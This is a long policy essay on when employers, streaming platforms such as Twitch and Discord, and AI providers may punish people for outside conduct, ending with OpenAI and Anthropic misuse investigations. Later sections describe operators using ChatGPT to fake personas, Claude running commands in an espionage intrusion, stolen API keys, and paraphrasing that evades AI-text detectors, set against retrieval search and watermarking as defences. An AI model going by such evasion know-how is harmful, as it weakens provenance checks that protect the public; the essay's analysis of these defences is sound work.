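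The Board had presumed a nexus in an earlier case against a man who shot his fiancée, but it declined to do so for West because she had not shot anyone and the agency had not accused her of firing on purpose. West had worked for two months after her arrest without problems, and her managers had then rated her above expectations. The official who removed her claimed to have lost confidence in her judgement, but could not identify any part of loan servicing that she could no longer do. The official also suggested that colleagues might feel unsafe, which the Board called speculative because no colleague had complained. The Board also rejected a general appeal to the agency's reputation, because nobody explained how the shooting had interfered with the agency's work.

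The Board accepts predictions as evidence. Guttenberg's agency did not have to wait for a defence lawyer to discredit him in court, but it could name the duty at risk and explain how the lie would affect it, while West's agency could do neither.

Since 30 July 2026, the government has had a way around this requirement. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, can itself remove employees for conduct after they were hired. OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026) tells agencies to connect their evidence to a listed factor, such as criminal or dishonest conduct, and does not mention nexus. GovExec's *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings* (2026) quotes Jenny Mattingly of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, who warned that such broad criteria make it easier to politicise removals. OPM has also proposed to hear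 the appeals itself. AI companies' usage policies work in much the same way, since the company that lists the forbidden conduct also decides who has broken the rules.

### Damage to reputation

Canadian arbitrators commonly use a test from *Re Millhaven Fibres*, an Ontario decision of 1967. As the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal explained in *Cape Breton-Victoria Regional School Board v. Canadian Union of Public Employees* (2011), the burden of proof is on the employer, and one or more of five factors can establish the nexus:

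- the conduct harms the company's reputation or product
- it leaves the employee unable to do the job satisfactorily
- other employees refuse to work with the person, or are reluctant or unable to
- the employee has committed a serious crime that injures the reputation of the company and its employees
- it makes it harder for the company to manage its operations and direct its workforce

Read literally, the first factor would let an employer dismiss someone over the slightest embarrassment. The court noticed that this reading would also make the factor about serious crime pointless. Arbitrators therefore ask what a reasonable and fair-minded person would think after learning all the relevant facts. The employer need not prove that its reputation has already suffered, but it must show that keeping the employee would do so much damage that the employment would become untenable. Arbitrators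 also weigh the employee's privacy against the employer's interest.

This standard can protect people whose conduct almost everyone condemns. In the Nova Scotia case, a school board dismissed a caretaker in his forties over a sexual relationship with a 15-year-old student from a school where he did not work. The relationship was legal then, though Canada has since raised its age of consent. The arbitrator called the conduct repugnant but found little or no nexus with the job, and suspended him for three months for other misconduct. The court upheld her decision as reasonable, although it doubted that her reasons removed the harm to the board's reputation. Many parents would probably have decided differently, which shows how much the outcome depends on who judges what a fair-minded person would think.

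Employers do better when they have grounds besides harm to their reputation. HR Insider's *Off-Duty Assault of Co-Worker Is Just Cause to Terminate* describes an airline that dismissed a pilot charged with assaulting a colleague at home. The airline had already proved the other four factors, and the arbitrator accepted potential damage to its reputation as enough, though it could not show any actual damage.

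American federal law gives more weight to harm to an agency's reputation when an employee's off-duty conduct contradicts the agency's purpose. In *Davis v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, the court relied on an earlier ruling that such misconduct can undermine public confidence, and so impair the agency's efficiency, even if it doesn't affect the employee's own performance.

An English court was stricter with the employer in a case about religious belief. Kristie Higgs, a school employee, shared Facebook posts that criticised teaching about gender fluidity and same-sex marriage, and one parent complained. In *Kristie Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that her dismissal was unlawful discrimination. The judges thought her conduct was unwise but that dismissing her was disproportionate. Few people could see her account, so there was little evidence of a risk to the school's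 reputation, and nothing suggested that she would treat gay or trans pupils differently.

### The Washington Post and Karen Attiah

A recent American dispute involved both reputation and other people's anger. On 11 September 2025, the day after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the Washington Post dismissed Karen Attiah, a columnist there for 11 years. Williams (2026) reports in *Jeff Bezos ordered to reinstate fired Black opinion writer at Washington Post* that she had written on Bluesky that she would not perform mourning for "a white man that espoused violence". The Post accused her of gross misconduct that harmed its integrity and might endanger its staff.

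Attiah's union contract allowed dismissal only for "good and sufficient cause". According to Axios' *Arbitrator says Washington Post writer wrongfully fired over Charlie Kirk posts* (2026), the union said this meant either gross misconduct or a series of escalating penalties. On 20 August 2026, the arbitrator, Sarah Miller Espinosa, ordered the Post to reinstate Attiah with full back pay. *Black Users More Likely To Share Social Media Content*, an article in the conservative Free Beacon that quotes the decision at length, reports that Espinosa thought the posts were ill-timed and possibly harmful to the paper's reputation, but not gross misconduct.

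Espinosa also rejected the safety argument. Strangers had threatened Attiah and the Post, and she held that those strangers were responsible for their own threats. The Second Circuit had reasoned similarly about the students and parents who were angry at Case Leroy's photograph. If threats could justify a dismissal, people could get a columnist fired by making threats.

Calling the posts "off-duty" is also questionable. Attiah's managers had praised her social media presence in a performance review and counted it as part of her contribution to the paper. That praise connected her posts more closely with her job, but it also made them harder to treat as misconduct. A few days after the decision, Washingtonian's *Karen Attiah Is Still Waiting for the Washington Post to Call* (2026) reported that she had not yet heard from the paper.

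Other people who lost their jobs over posts about Kirk have recovered money. PBS reports that a Florida state agency agreed to pay a biologist $485,000 and that Austin Peay State University in Tennessee reinstated a professor and paid him $500,000. Both employers are public, so the First Amendment restricts them. A private at-will employee who wrote the same words usually could not rely on the Constitution or a union contract.

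### A nexus rule for AI providers

AI providers are closer to at-will employers than to the Washington Post. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to prove a link between outside harm and its service before closing an account, though Anthropic's rules contain a weak nexus requirement because they cover only what people do with its products.

A nexus rule would let an AI provider act on a user's outside conduct only when that conduct is connected to the service. The best argument for the rule is that a provider sells access to a tool and is not responsible for its users' character in general. Without the rule, a provider could close an account over a protest, an unpopular book or a criminal charge that has nothing to do with AI. Users could not tell which parts of their lives counted, and a provider could hide a political or commercial motive behind a vague standard, which are the two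 dangers in *Doe*. The rule would also protect privacy, because a provider would have no reason to investigate what its users do elsewhere.

The burden of proof should fall on the provider, as it does on the employer, because the provider has the logs and the user often doesn't know what raised suspicion. How much proof to require is harder to settle. In the invented example of the essay writers, two-thirds of the flagged students had cheated. Under a preponderance of the evidence standard, a provider could claim that each flagged student was more likely than not a cheat and ban them all, including the 80 who were innocent. In West's case, the Board looked at her own work, not at how often people who fire guns at home turn out to be bad loan officers. A provider that followed the Board's approach would need evidence about the particular user, beyond the score from an automated system.

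An account usually matters less than a job, so weaker evidence might justify milder measures. West's agency suspended her while the criminal charges were pending and removed her only later. A provider could likewise restrict an account while it looked for a link, and impose a permanent ban only if it found one.

A nexus rule would achieve little, however, if "reputational harm" counted as a nexus. Suppose a newspaper reports that a convicted fraudster had a Claude subscription, which he used only for recipes. Anthropic could close his account on the ground that the story harmed its reputation. The same reasoning would cover any user who became notorious, so journalists and campaigners could get people banned by publicising their subscriptions. The Canadian test of the fair-minded person would screen out some of these cases, but in Canada an independent arbitrator applies it, whereas a provider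 would be judging its own claim of harm.

Employers also have a better claim than AI providers to act on outside conduct to protect their reputations. Brown represented the Marine Corps to the families he served, and readers associated Attiah's opinions with the Post. People don't assume that a ChatGPT subscriber speaks for OpenAI. If the model helped cause harm, the provider can rely on that fact without citing its reputation. Damage to reputation alone should therefore not count as a nexus for a provider.

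### What would count as a link

The link is clearest when the output itself did the harm, as with the articles that the Iranian operation published under invented names, or a phishing email that ChatGPT wrote and a victim opened. The provider has to match the harmful text or image to an output from the account, which can take technical work, and show that it contributed to the harm. Unrelated use by the same person, such as an arsonist using Claude to write a birthday card, does not establish a link.

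A provider can also establish a nexus by showing that someone used the account to prepare the harm, even if no output reached the victim. A burglar might ask which alarms stop working in a power cut and then break into a house that has one. A homeowner might ask the same question innocently, so the provider would normally need outside evidence, such as a police report, and a conversation that fits the particular crime. A man who only tells ChatGPT how much he hates a colleague has not used it to plan an attack, but the link becomes much stronger if he also asks how to find out when she leaves work. The nexus rule governs only whether the provider may punish him; the decision to warn the police should depend on how much danger she is in.

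Finally, the conduct may endanger the service or its users, even if the person never used the model for it. Selling stolen ChatGPT passwords on a forum directly endangers other users, and threatening OpenAI's engineers endangers the people who run the service. As in West's case, the provider should have to name the danger, and the fact that other users might feel uneasy about sharing a service with an offender should not be enough.

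For the same reason, providers should not presume a nexus, as federal agencies do for egregious crimes. That presumption rests on the trust that colleagues and the public must place in an official, and a user holds no office. If a provider learned that a user had a conviction for child abuse, it would have to explain how his account put someone at risk. That would be difficult for a chatbot that each person uses alone, unless his requests gave some sign of the risk, and much easier for a service where he could message children.

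## Twitch and Discord: banning users for what they do elsewhere

Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, and Discord, a chat service where people talk in groups called servers, both put strangers in contact. Both ban people for things they did elsewhere, and neither requires a criminal conviction. They resemble AI providers more than schools or employers do, because they are private companies that enforce their own terms against millions of account holders.

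### The allegations of 2020

From February 2018, Twitch had a one-line rule that it might act against hateful conduct or harassment off Twitch that targeted Twitch users. Marinett (2021), in *The new frontier of platform policy*, found that it remained unclear when or how Twitch would enforce this rule.

In June 2020, hundreds of people posted stories on Twitter about abuse by streamers and others in the industry, and one gamer collected more than 400 of them in a public document. Willis, Clayden and Polley (2026), in *Community-based policing and emerging informal systems of justice*, studied 150 of the stories, which accused 83 people. The largest group, 37 stories, concerned toxic relationships. Another 21 described non-sexual bullying or harassment, and 12 alleged rape. The researchers judged that about 15 per cent described a sexual offence that prosecutors could have charged. Only five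 involved the police, and one of the accused was eventually found guilty, so Twitch would have done almost nothing if it had waited for the courts.

Twitch announced on 24 June 2020 that it was reviewing the cases and would begin issuing permanent suspensions. It said many of the incidents had happened off Twitch and it needed more information about them. Over the summer it banned several well-known streamers without giving public reasons. At least one had admitted to some of the conduct. Many other streamers who faced serious accusations kept their accounts, and Twitch did not explain why.

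### What the 2021 policy covers

Twitch replaced its single line with a fuller policy in April 2021. According to Twitch's *Our Plan for Addressing Severe Off-Service Misconduct* (2021), moderators who review an incident on Twitch can take related conduct elsewhere into account. If a viewer abuses a streamer during a broadcast and continues on Twitter, the tweets count as evidence. Twitch said the vast majority of its off-service cases were of this kind.

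The policy also covers severe offences that a user commits entirely elsewhere:

- deadly violence, violent extremism, and terrorist activity or recruitment
- explicit or credible threats of mass violence
- leading or belonging to a known hate group
- sexual assault, or acting as an accomplice to it
- sexual exploitation of children, including grooming
- endangering the physical safety of the Twitch community, for instance by threatening violence at a Twitch event
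- explicit or credible threats against Twitch or its staff

Twitch investigates conduct wholly outside its service only if the conduct falls into one of these categories. Most of them are crimes almost everywhere, though belonging to a hate group is generally legal in the United States. Twitch can act even if the victim does not use Twitch or the offender had no account at the time.

Twitch's stated reason is that such offences pose a "substantial safety risk" to its community. According to its *Community Guidelines*, the company believes that people who have committed them are more likely to break its rules or endanger its users. The guidelines cite no data to support this belief, which works like the presumption of nexus that American federal agencies can use for egregious crimes.

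The prediction is convincing for a streamer who has exploited fans, because he gets his fans through Twitch. As Marinett points out, popular streamers can have tens of thousands of simultaneous viewers, who may see them as representatives of the platform. The prediction is much less convincing for someone who only watches. Twitch's rule applies to everyone, unlike YouTube's equivalent, which applies only to people who make videos. However, the only bans under it that have become public are those of streamers.

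### How Twitch handles a case

Twitch expected most cases to start with a report, but Abril (2021), in *Twitch may now ban users for 'severe misconduct'*, noted that it might also act on news coverage or police reports. Anyone can email a dedicated address, and only a small group within Twitch and its outside investigators sees the messages. The investigators are from a law firm, which Twitch did not name, that specialises in workplace and campus cases, including sexual assault.

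Twitch needs this help because it has no record of what users do elsewhere. It has its own data on a broadcast in which a streamer uses a slur, but when someone accuses a streamer of assault at a convention, it depends on interviews and on what other people can send, such as messages, video or police filings. Its staff or the law firm must verify this evidence before the company acts.

Twitch's standard of proof is a "preponderance of evidence", the standard American agencies must meet to remove an employee. Marinett calls it relatively low, and argues that civil courts can use it safely only because they also provide procedural safeguards and appeals.

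Twitch has become stricter about the evidence it accepts. In 2021, it would "generally require" verifiable evidence, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Twitch to punish misconduct that happens outside of Twitch*. The current guidelines drop the word "generally". Screenshots from people who were not directly involved are usually not enough unless other evidence supports them or the outside investigator confirms they are authentic. A victim's own report can still count with appropriate evidence.

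Twitch said it would not act against an account until it had finished investigating. This protects innocent streamers, but lets a dangerous one keep broadcasting during the investigation. The usual penalty is an indefinite suspension, which can end a professional streamer's main source of income. Twitch has said it can instead exclude a streamer from promotions or from its Partner programme, the more lucrative of its two revenue-sharing schemes, but Marinett could not establish how often it does so.

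Twitch's guidelines let it decline to act, or lift a suspension on appeal, if the offence happened in the distant past, the user has gone through rehabilitation such as a prison sentence, and investigators find no clear and present danger. Twitch allows no appeal for the most serious offences that create a physical risk, however long ago they happened.

### Discord's narrower rule

Discord announced its own policy in February 2022. *Addressing Harmful off Platform Behavior* (2022) limits the policy to the "highest-harm threats": violent extremism, threats of violence, acts of violence, and sexualising children. Discord said it would consider such conduct when deciding whether an account had broken a specific rule, and might also review the user's posts on Discord.

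Discord's examples of credible evidence are public posts on another platform that it can confidently attribute to a Discord user, law enforcement actions or requests, legal requests, and coverage by a reputable journalistic source. All but the public posts come from someone who has already looked into the matter. Discord therefore has less fact-finding to do than Twitch, and it announced no outside investigators. But a victim who has told neither the police nor a journalist may have no evidence that Discord would accept. Few of the 2020 stories that Willis and colleagues studied involved the police.

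Discord also said it might not act if the conduct happened long ago, the person had been through rehabilitation or punishment, and there was no evidence of the behaviour on Discord.

The current version, in Discord's *Off-Platform Behaviors Policy Explainer*, covers only conduct that physically harms other people or risks doing so. Discord must have "high confidence" both that the conduct happened and that it has identified the right account or server. That sounds considerably stricter than Twitch's standard, though Discord does not define "high confidence". Where the earlier version referred to "the distant past", this one specifies more than five years ago. Discord now also lists the absence of any material risk of physical harm, on or off its service, as a reason not to act.

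### What has happened since

Outsiders can't tell how often the companies use these powers. Twitch's first transparency report recorded more than 1.1 million enforcement actions against accounts in the second half of 2020, but Marinett found that it had no figures for off-platform conduct. No overall count of off-service bans has surfaced from either company since. BSR's *Twitch Human Rights Impact Assessment*, an outside review, excluded off-service harassment from its scope.

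Twitch has extended its list of off-platform offences to include sponsoring a hate group, publishing someone's private details with malicious intent, sending armed police to someone's home with a false report, and persistently spreading harmful misinformation. Figures exist for one small part of this policy, the misinformation rule, under which Twitch considers what a user does both on and off the platform. Twitch reported 10 enforcements in 2023 and two in the first half of 2024. Twitch's *Report March 2026* (2026) lists one indefinite suspension for 2025, when the company also acted against an average of about 7.6 million fake accounts and bots a month.

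In its *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for 2024, Twitch attributes the low numbers to deterrence and to its live format, which it considers poorly suited to misinformation. Both explanations are plausible, but the numbers would also be low if Twitch rarely looked for offenders. Its statements about how actively it looks are hard to reconcile. Twitch promises in its guidelines that it "will not actively monitor other websites", but its 2026 report describes internal teams that watch social media for bad actors who announce a move to Twitch.

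The best-documented dispute concerns Nairoby Quezada, a professional fighting-game player. Twitch banned him in September 2020, after he was accused of having a sexual relationship with a minor and apologised. Other accounts then cast doubt on the accusation. In October, Quezada denied it and said that he had been sexually assaulted, which he had come to understand only in therapy. He later said that he had appealed. When Marinett wrote about the case a year after the ban, Twitch had not commented on the ban or the appeal. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Twitch had relied on the apology, or what evidence would be enough to outweigh a confession that Quezada had withdrawn.

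Discord's known cases involve much less doubt about the facts, but it is harder to see what the bans achieved. The Irish Times (2025) reported that Discord had suspended the account of Tyler Robinson, the suspect in the killing of Charlie Kirk, under its off-platform policy. The suspension came after his arrest, according to The Daily Beast. Discord also deactivated the account of Thomas Crooks, who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024. Fox News reported that Crooks had rarely used the account and that the company found no evidence he had planned the attack there. Robinson was in custody and Crooks was dead, so neither ban could prevent another attack, and their value was mainly symbolic. Marinett thinks symbolic bans can still do some good, because they show users what a community will not tolerate.

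Policing outside conduct can also distract a company from what is on its own servers. In May 2022, less than two months after Discord's new guidelines took effect, a gunman killed 10 people at a grocery store in Buffalo. He had posted about his plans on Discord.

Both companies have since introduced milder penalties for ordinary violations. Platformer's *Inside Discord’s reform movement for banned users* describes how Discord can temporarily stop someone who posts gore from uploading media, while keeping zero tolerance for violent extremism and for sexualising children. Twitch can now suspend users from streaming and chatting separately, according to Dataconomy, but it still bans them completely and indefinitely for the most serious violations. It is hard to design a penalty that matches off-service conduct, such as an assault at a party, because the person did not misuse a particular feature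 that the platform could restrict.

### A company as a court

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in response to the 2021 policy that Twitch's "reach risks exceeding its grasp". Marinett argued in more detail that moderators know how to judge content in front of them but have little experience of weighing testimony about a sexual assault. The 2020 stories show how difficult that can be. Of the 33 accused people who responded publicly, 10 denied the allegations and seven countered them with evidence. Two of the alleged victims were also accused in other people's stories.

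Sara Clemens, then Twitch's chief operating officer, called the policy a "necessary next step" against online harm. Hiring a specialist law firm was a reasonable answer to the complaint about competence, but it does less to address fairness, since the firm works for Twitch and outsiders cannot examine its methods. Twitch told a reporter that the accused would have a chance to respond, but did not put this in the policy. There, it commits only to informing the parties "where appropriate", and it may stay silent in cases of illegal behaviour to preserve evidence. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, pointed out that users might not learn of a report until they were penalised. Almost everything on Twitch's list is illegal somewhere, so the exception could easily become normal practice.

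Twitch's secrecy about its cases leads to complaints of selective enforcement and also makes them harder to assess. Willis and colleagues found that Twitch officially removed only a small number of the people accused in 2020, while a larger number left the industry anyway. Twitch may have had good reasons for not removing the others, including a lack of proof. It declines to discuss cases to protect the people involved, which is a serious reason, since even naming the rule a streamer broke could identify his victim. But Twitch could publish yearly totals of reports, bans and successful appeals without identifying anyone. Marinett also suggests explaining in general terms how investigations and appeals work.

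Both companies try to deter false reports by punishing the people who make them. Twitch suspends accounts that submit many frivolous reports or encourage others to submit fake ones. Discord disregards content altered to frame a user, and PC Gamer's *Discord bans 'anti-vaccination content' and 'misleading' Covid-19 information* notes that the company may also act against users who report in bad faith. These penalties do little to deter someone who has no account or can easily open a new one. Verifying reports protects users better, so Twitch's stricter policy on screenshots is more useful than its penalties.

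### When users never meet

Twitch's argument depends on its users needing protection from each other. If a streamer grooms teenagers he meets through his channel, closing the channel cuts off his access to them. People who use ChatGPT or Claude mostly talk to the model alone, so banning the same man would not make other users safer. The argument works better for features that connect users, such as the custom versions of ChatGPT that one person builds and others can use. Even there, OpenAI could stop him from publishing them without closing his account.

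An AI provider's case for a ban must therefore rest on protecting people outside the service. Discord's current policy has a similar basis, since it covers physical harm to anyone, whether or not they use Discord. But violent groups can also recruit and organise on Discord, so a ban there can separate an offender from his accomplices. A chatbot ban takes away only the model's help, so it protects a child only if the offender was using Claude to write messages to her and cannot easily get the same help elsewhere.

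The evidence would differ too. A streamer's victim usually knows who the streamer is and where he broadcasts, and can report him to Twitch. The victim of a fraudulent email rarely knows whether an AI model wrote it, let alone which company's. A chatbot provider would also find it harder to link an offender to an account with the high confidence Discord requires, because streamers perform in public under a known name, while a ChatGPT account is normally visible only to its owner and OpenAI. But OpenAI may have stored conversations in which the user prepared the offence.

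An AI provider could not investigate most of its bans the way Twitch investigates an assault. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, far more than any law firm could examine. Outside investigators would make sense only for the few cases in which a provider wants to ban someone over an allegation it cannot settle from its own logs. A short, published list of severe offences, like Twitch's original one, would help keep those cases few.

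## Influence operations and scams: tracing outputs across the internet

OpenAI usually needs evidence from outside ChatGPT to show that a user took part in a covert propaganda campaign. The posts may be ordinary political opinions, and the deceit lies in who publishes them and under what name. OpenAI gathered such evidence in two investigations it published in August and October 2026.

### From Substack comments to a think tank

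The August investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and ended with OpenAI banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it judged very likely to have originated in Russia. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for mostly English comments, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. One of them generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which routinely criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

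Investigators found the posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Most promoted the International Burke Institute, and some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo. On its website, the institute claimed to have an address in Israel and experts such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. None of the site's articles or country reports came from OpenAI's models.

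OpenAI's evidence is weaker for claims further removed from the accounts. The company could read the prompts and the published posts, so it had good grounds for connecting the two. The posts plainly promoted the website. But OpenAI had only indirect evidence about who ran the site, such as an article that called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The phrase suggests that the author spoke a Slavic language, but it doesn't show who employed them. A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI said it could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia.

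The institute used this gap in its defence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, quotes its statement that third parties' use of its name or publications is not in itself evidence of coordination. That is true, since anyone can promote a website, but it does not explain the copied articles or the list of experts. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor listed on the site, said she had no connection with the institute, and two other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

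OpenAI could justify the ban without settling who ran the institute, because the users had concealed where they were and asked ChatGPT to help them conceal who they were. The public accusation needed more justification, because it affected people who had no account and had never agreed to OpenAI's terms. A provider that publishes such a report therefore exercises authority off its platform, and an organisation it wrongly accused could not use the appeals process for banned users.

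The report also had effects that the ban could not have had. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that after OpenAI published it, the website corrected the byline on the migration article to name one of the real authors. The site was still online two days after the report.

### Measuring the damage

OpenAI found that the Burke operation's posts typically received few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. On the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three because its content appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of spreading to authentic audiences.

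The scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. Ben Nimmo, who devised it in 2020, now works on OpenAI's investigations team, so the company is rating its own cases on an employee's scale, but outsiders can check many of the numbers. OpenAI (2025) reported that the main X account of an operation it had first reported the year before had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets. The operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. The operation would have looked much more successful if judged by views alone.

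### Reports to an unknown superior

In October, OpenAI described a Russian operation in Latin America that it named "Dark Clark". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content.

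The reports described the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform that the operators appear to have controlled through an invented person named Mia Clark. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). It recruited local people who apparently did the research in good faith and seem to have written much of what it published without AI.

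OpenAI had one easy ground for the ban, because it does not offer its models in Russia and the operators had connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. It could act on that ground without any evidence of propaganda. But the same ground would cover a student in Moscow who used a VPN to get help with her physics homework, so it doesn't explain why these accounts deserved an investigation and a public report.

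The fakes that ChatGPT did help make are better grounds for the provider to act. The operators used it to produce forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and Antoniuk reports that some of this material appeared online. Several of the false stories spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. The outputs themselves deceived people, so the link between the accounts and the harm was direct. However, NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that fakes were a minority of the workload.

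The internal reports are harder to classify. A memo that tells a manager what the team did last month does not deceive the public, and a charity worker could ask ChatGPT for one in almost the same words. The memo is a violation only because of the work it describes. A nexus rule like those employers face can still cover it, because the operators were using the service to run a deception, even if they produced most of the deceptive material by other means. But the connection is weaker than in the Iranian case, and it would be too weak if the same person had only asked ChatGPT to check the spelling in an expenses claim.

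The memos were also good evidence that the operators worked for a covert campaign, but weak evidence of what it had achieved. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superior. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

OpenAI had to look elsewhere for that. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to pose as the education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet did report one such event. According to NPR, a Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

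OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest rating it has given any operation it has disrupted, because a politician had responded in public. The rating covers the whole operation, which used ChatGPT mostly to write up the results, so it is a poor measure of how much harm the ban could prevent.

The center's local researchers apparently did not know whom they were working for. If any of them had used ChatGPT to summarise an interview, a search for accounts connected with the operation might have found theirs too, and banning all of those accounts would have punished them as well.

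### Invented journalists and real editors

OpenAI had stronger evidence against the Iranian operation with the seven invented journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft the emails pitching them to editors. When an article appeared under the byline in the email, the connection was easy to establish. Antoniuk reports that the articles ran between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

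The same operators generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. It has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's finding that operations that get content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

That finding suggests that editors are often better placed than AI providers to stop such an operation. An editor can ask a new contributor for a video call or phone a previous employer. OpenAI sees a draft article and a covering email, which a genuine freelancer might also ask ChatGPT to improve. Outlets can also remove what they have published. NPR reports that the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later took down their author pages. Another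 invented author had posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can publish without review. The section's rules forbid "Pretending to be someone you're not", but the posts were still up when NPR reported on them.

OpenAI did not name any of the outlets in its report, so journalists had to identify them. OpenAI may have wanted to spare editors who had acted in good faith. But a list of the articles would have been more useful to those outlets' readers than the news that some accounts had lost access to ChatGPT.

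### When the provider has a stake

In June 2026, OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes how one cluster produced comments and images claiming that AI data centers were raising electricity prices for average families. OpenAI depends on data centers, and many Americans sincerely make the same complaint. OpenAI also linked one of the clusters to false claims about the company itself, but found no sign that the claims had spread.

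At a public event about the case, OpenAI's investigators said they target deceptive behaviour and hidden coordination rather than legitimate political debate. That is the right distinction, and it is why the Iranian articles were violations. But the evidence of coordination is mostly in OpenAI's own logs, so a critic of data centers who lost an account could not easily show that the company had mistaken a group of like-minded neighbours for a foreign campaign. OpenAI could reduce suspicion about such bans by letting an independent researcher examine the evidence whenever a campaign's message threatens the company's business.

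### A scam compound and stolen keys

The tip for another investigation came from the messaging service WhatsApp. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had banned accounts run from Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds and human trafficking. The users used ChatGPT to help with romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police investigations. They also made posters for fake jobs, which may have lured people into forced labour. OpenAI found evidence of hundreds of victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but could not say the total number of victims or the total amount stolen.

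The accounts also contained the compound's paperwork, including records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts, though OpenAI said it could not determine any individual's circumstances from them. Some of the people who typed fraudulent messages into ChatGPT may therefore have been prisoners themselves. Banning them would be reasonable, since they were using the messages to defraud others, but it would not help them. OpenAI also passed its findings to the authorities, who, unlike OpenAI, could free anyone being held.

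Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers a wider range of misuse, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. The company stresses that its cases are notable, not typical. Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", or how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an operation, whereas OpenAI's Breakout Scale measures an audience. Uplift is more useful for deciding what a provider should do because it concerns the provider's own contribution. But it is harder to check, since it requires guessing what the attackers could have done without Claude.

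Anthropic could see much more of the harm in its hacking cases than OpenAI could in its propaganda cases. In one operation, whose methods and targets fit a Russian state espionage group, Claude ran commands directly on victims' systems and helped sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A propagandist's account contains only the text of a post, but when an AI agent carries out an attack, the provider's logs can contain a record of the attack itself. The provider therefore relies less on evidence from outside its platform to see the harm, even though the victims are elsewhere.

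Investigators who rely on logs can also blame the wrong party. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into companies and stole the keys their software used to reach AI models. The criminals used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Traffic sent with a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner, so a provider that closed the owner's account without further inquiry would punish a victim.

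### Tying an output to an account

Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI's investigators may still have the text the company's model produced. They can search the internet for an unusual sentence the model wrote for a suspicious account, or search the company's stored outputs for text that matches a suspicious post.

The second approach can tolerate some editing. Krishna, Song, Karpinska and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, stored 15 million outputs of a language model, had another model paraphrase some of them, and searched the store for text similar in meaning to the paraphrases. The search detected between 80 and 97 per cent of the paraphrased outputs, depending on the setting, while wrongly matching 1 per cent of human-written texts.

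An error rate of 1 per cent is still too high for searching the whole internet. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators check 100,000 public comments, of which a covert operation wrote 500, and the search catches 90 per cent of those. They would find 450 of the operation's comments but wrongly match 995 by other people, so more than two-thirds of the matches would be false. It is therefore safer to start from an account that already looks suspicious. A match on a single short comment should also never be enough for a ban, since thousands of people may write "Europe should stop paying for this war" without any help from ChatGPT.

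Matching also requires the provider to have kept the text. OpenAI stated on its help pages in 2025 that it removed deleted chats within 30 days unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons, and that some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. The Iranian articles appeared over about 15 months, so a text deleted early on might have been gone before anyone looked for it. Longer retention would help investigators, but it would also mean storing the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

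A provider can watermark its model's text without storing any of it. A language model writes by choosing each next word, or piece of a word, from several plausible candidates. A watermark uses a secret key to bias those choices slightly. Readers don't notice, but a program with the key can add up the biases over a long passage and calculate whether they are too regular to be chance. Google built such a system, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbot.

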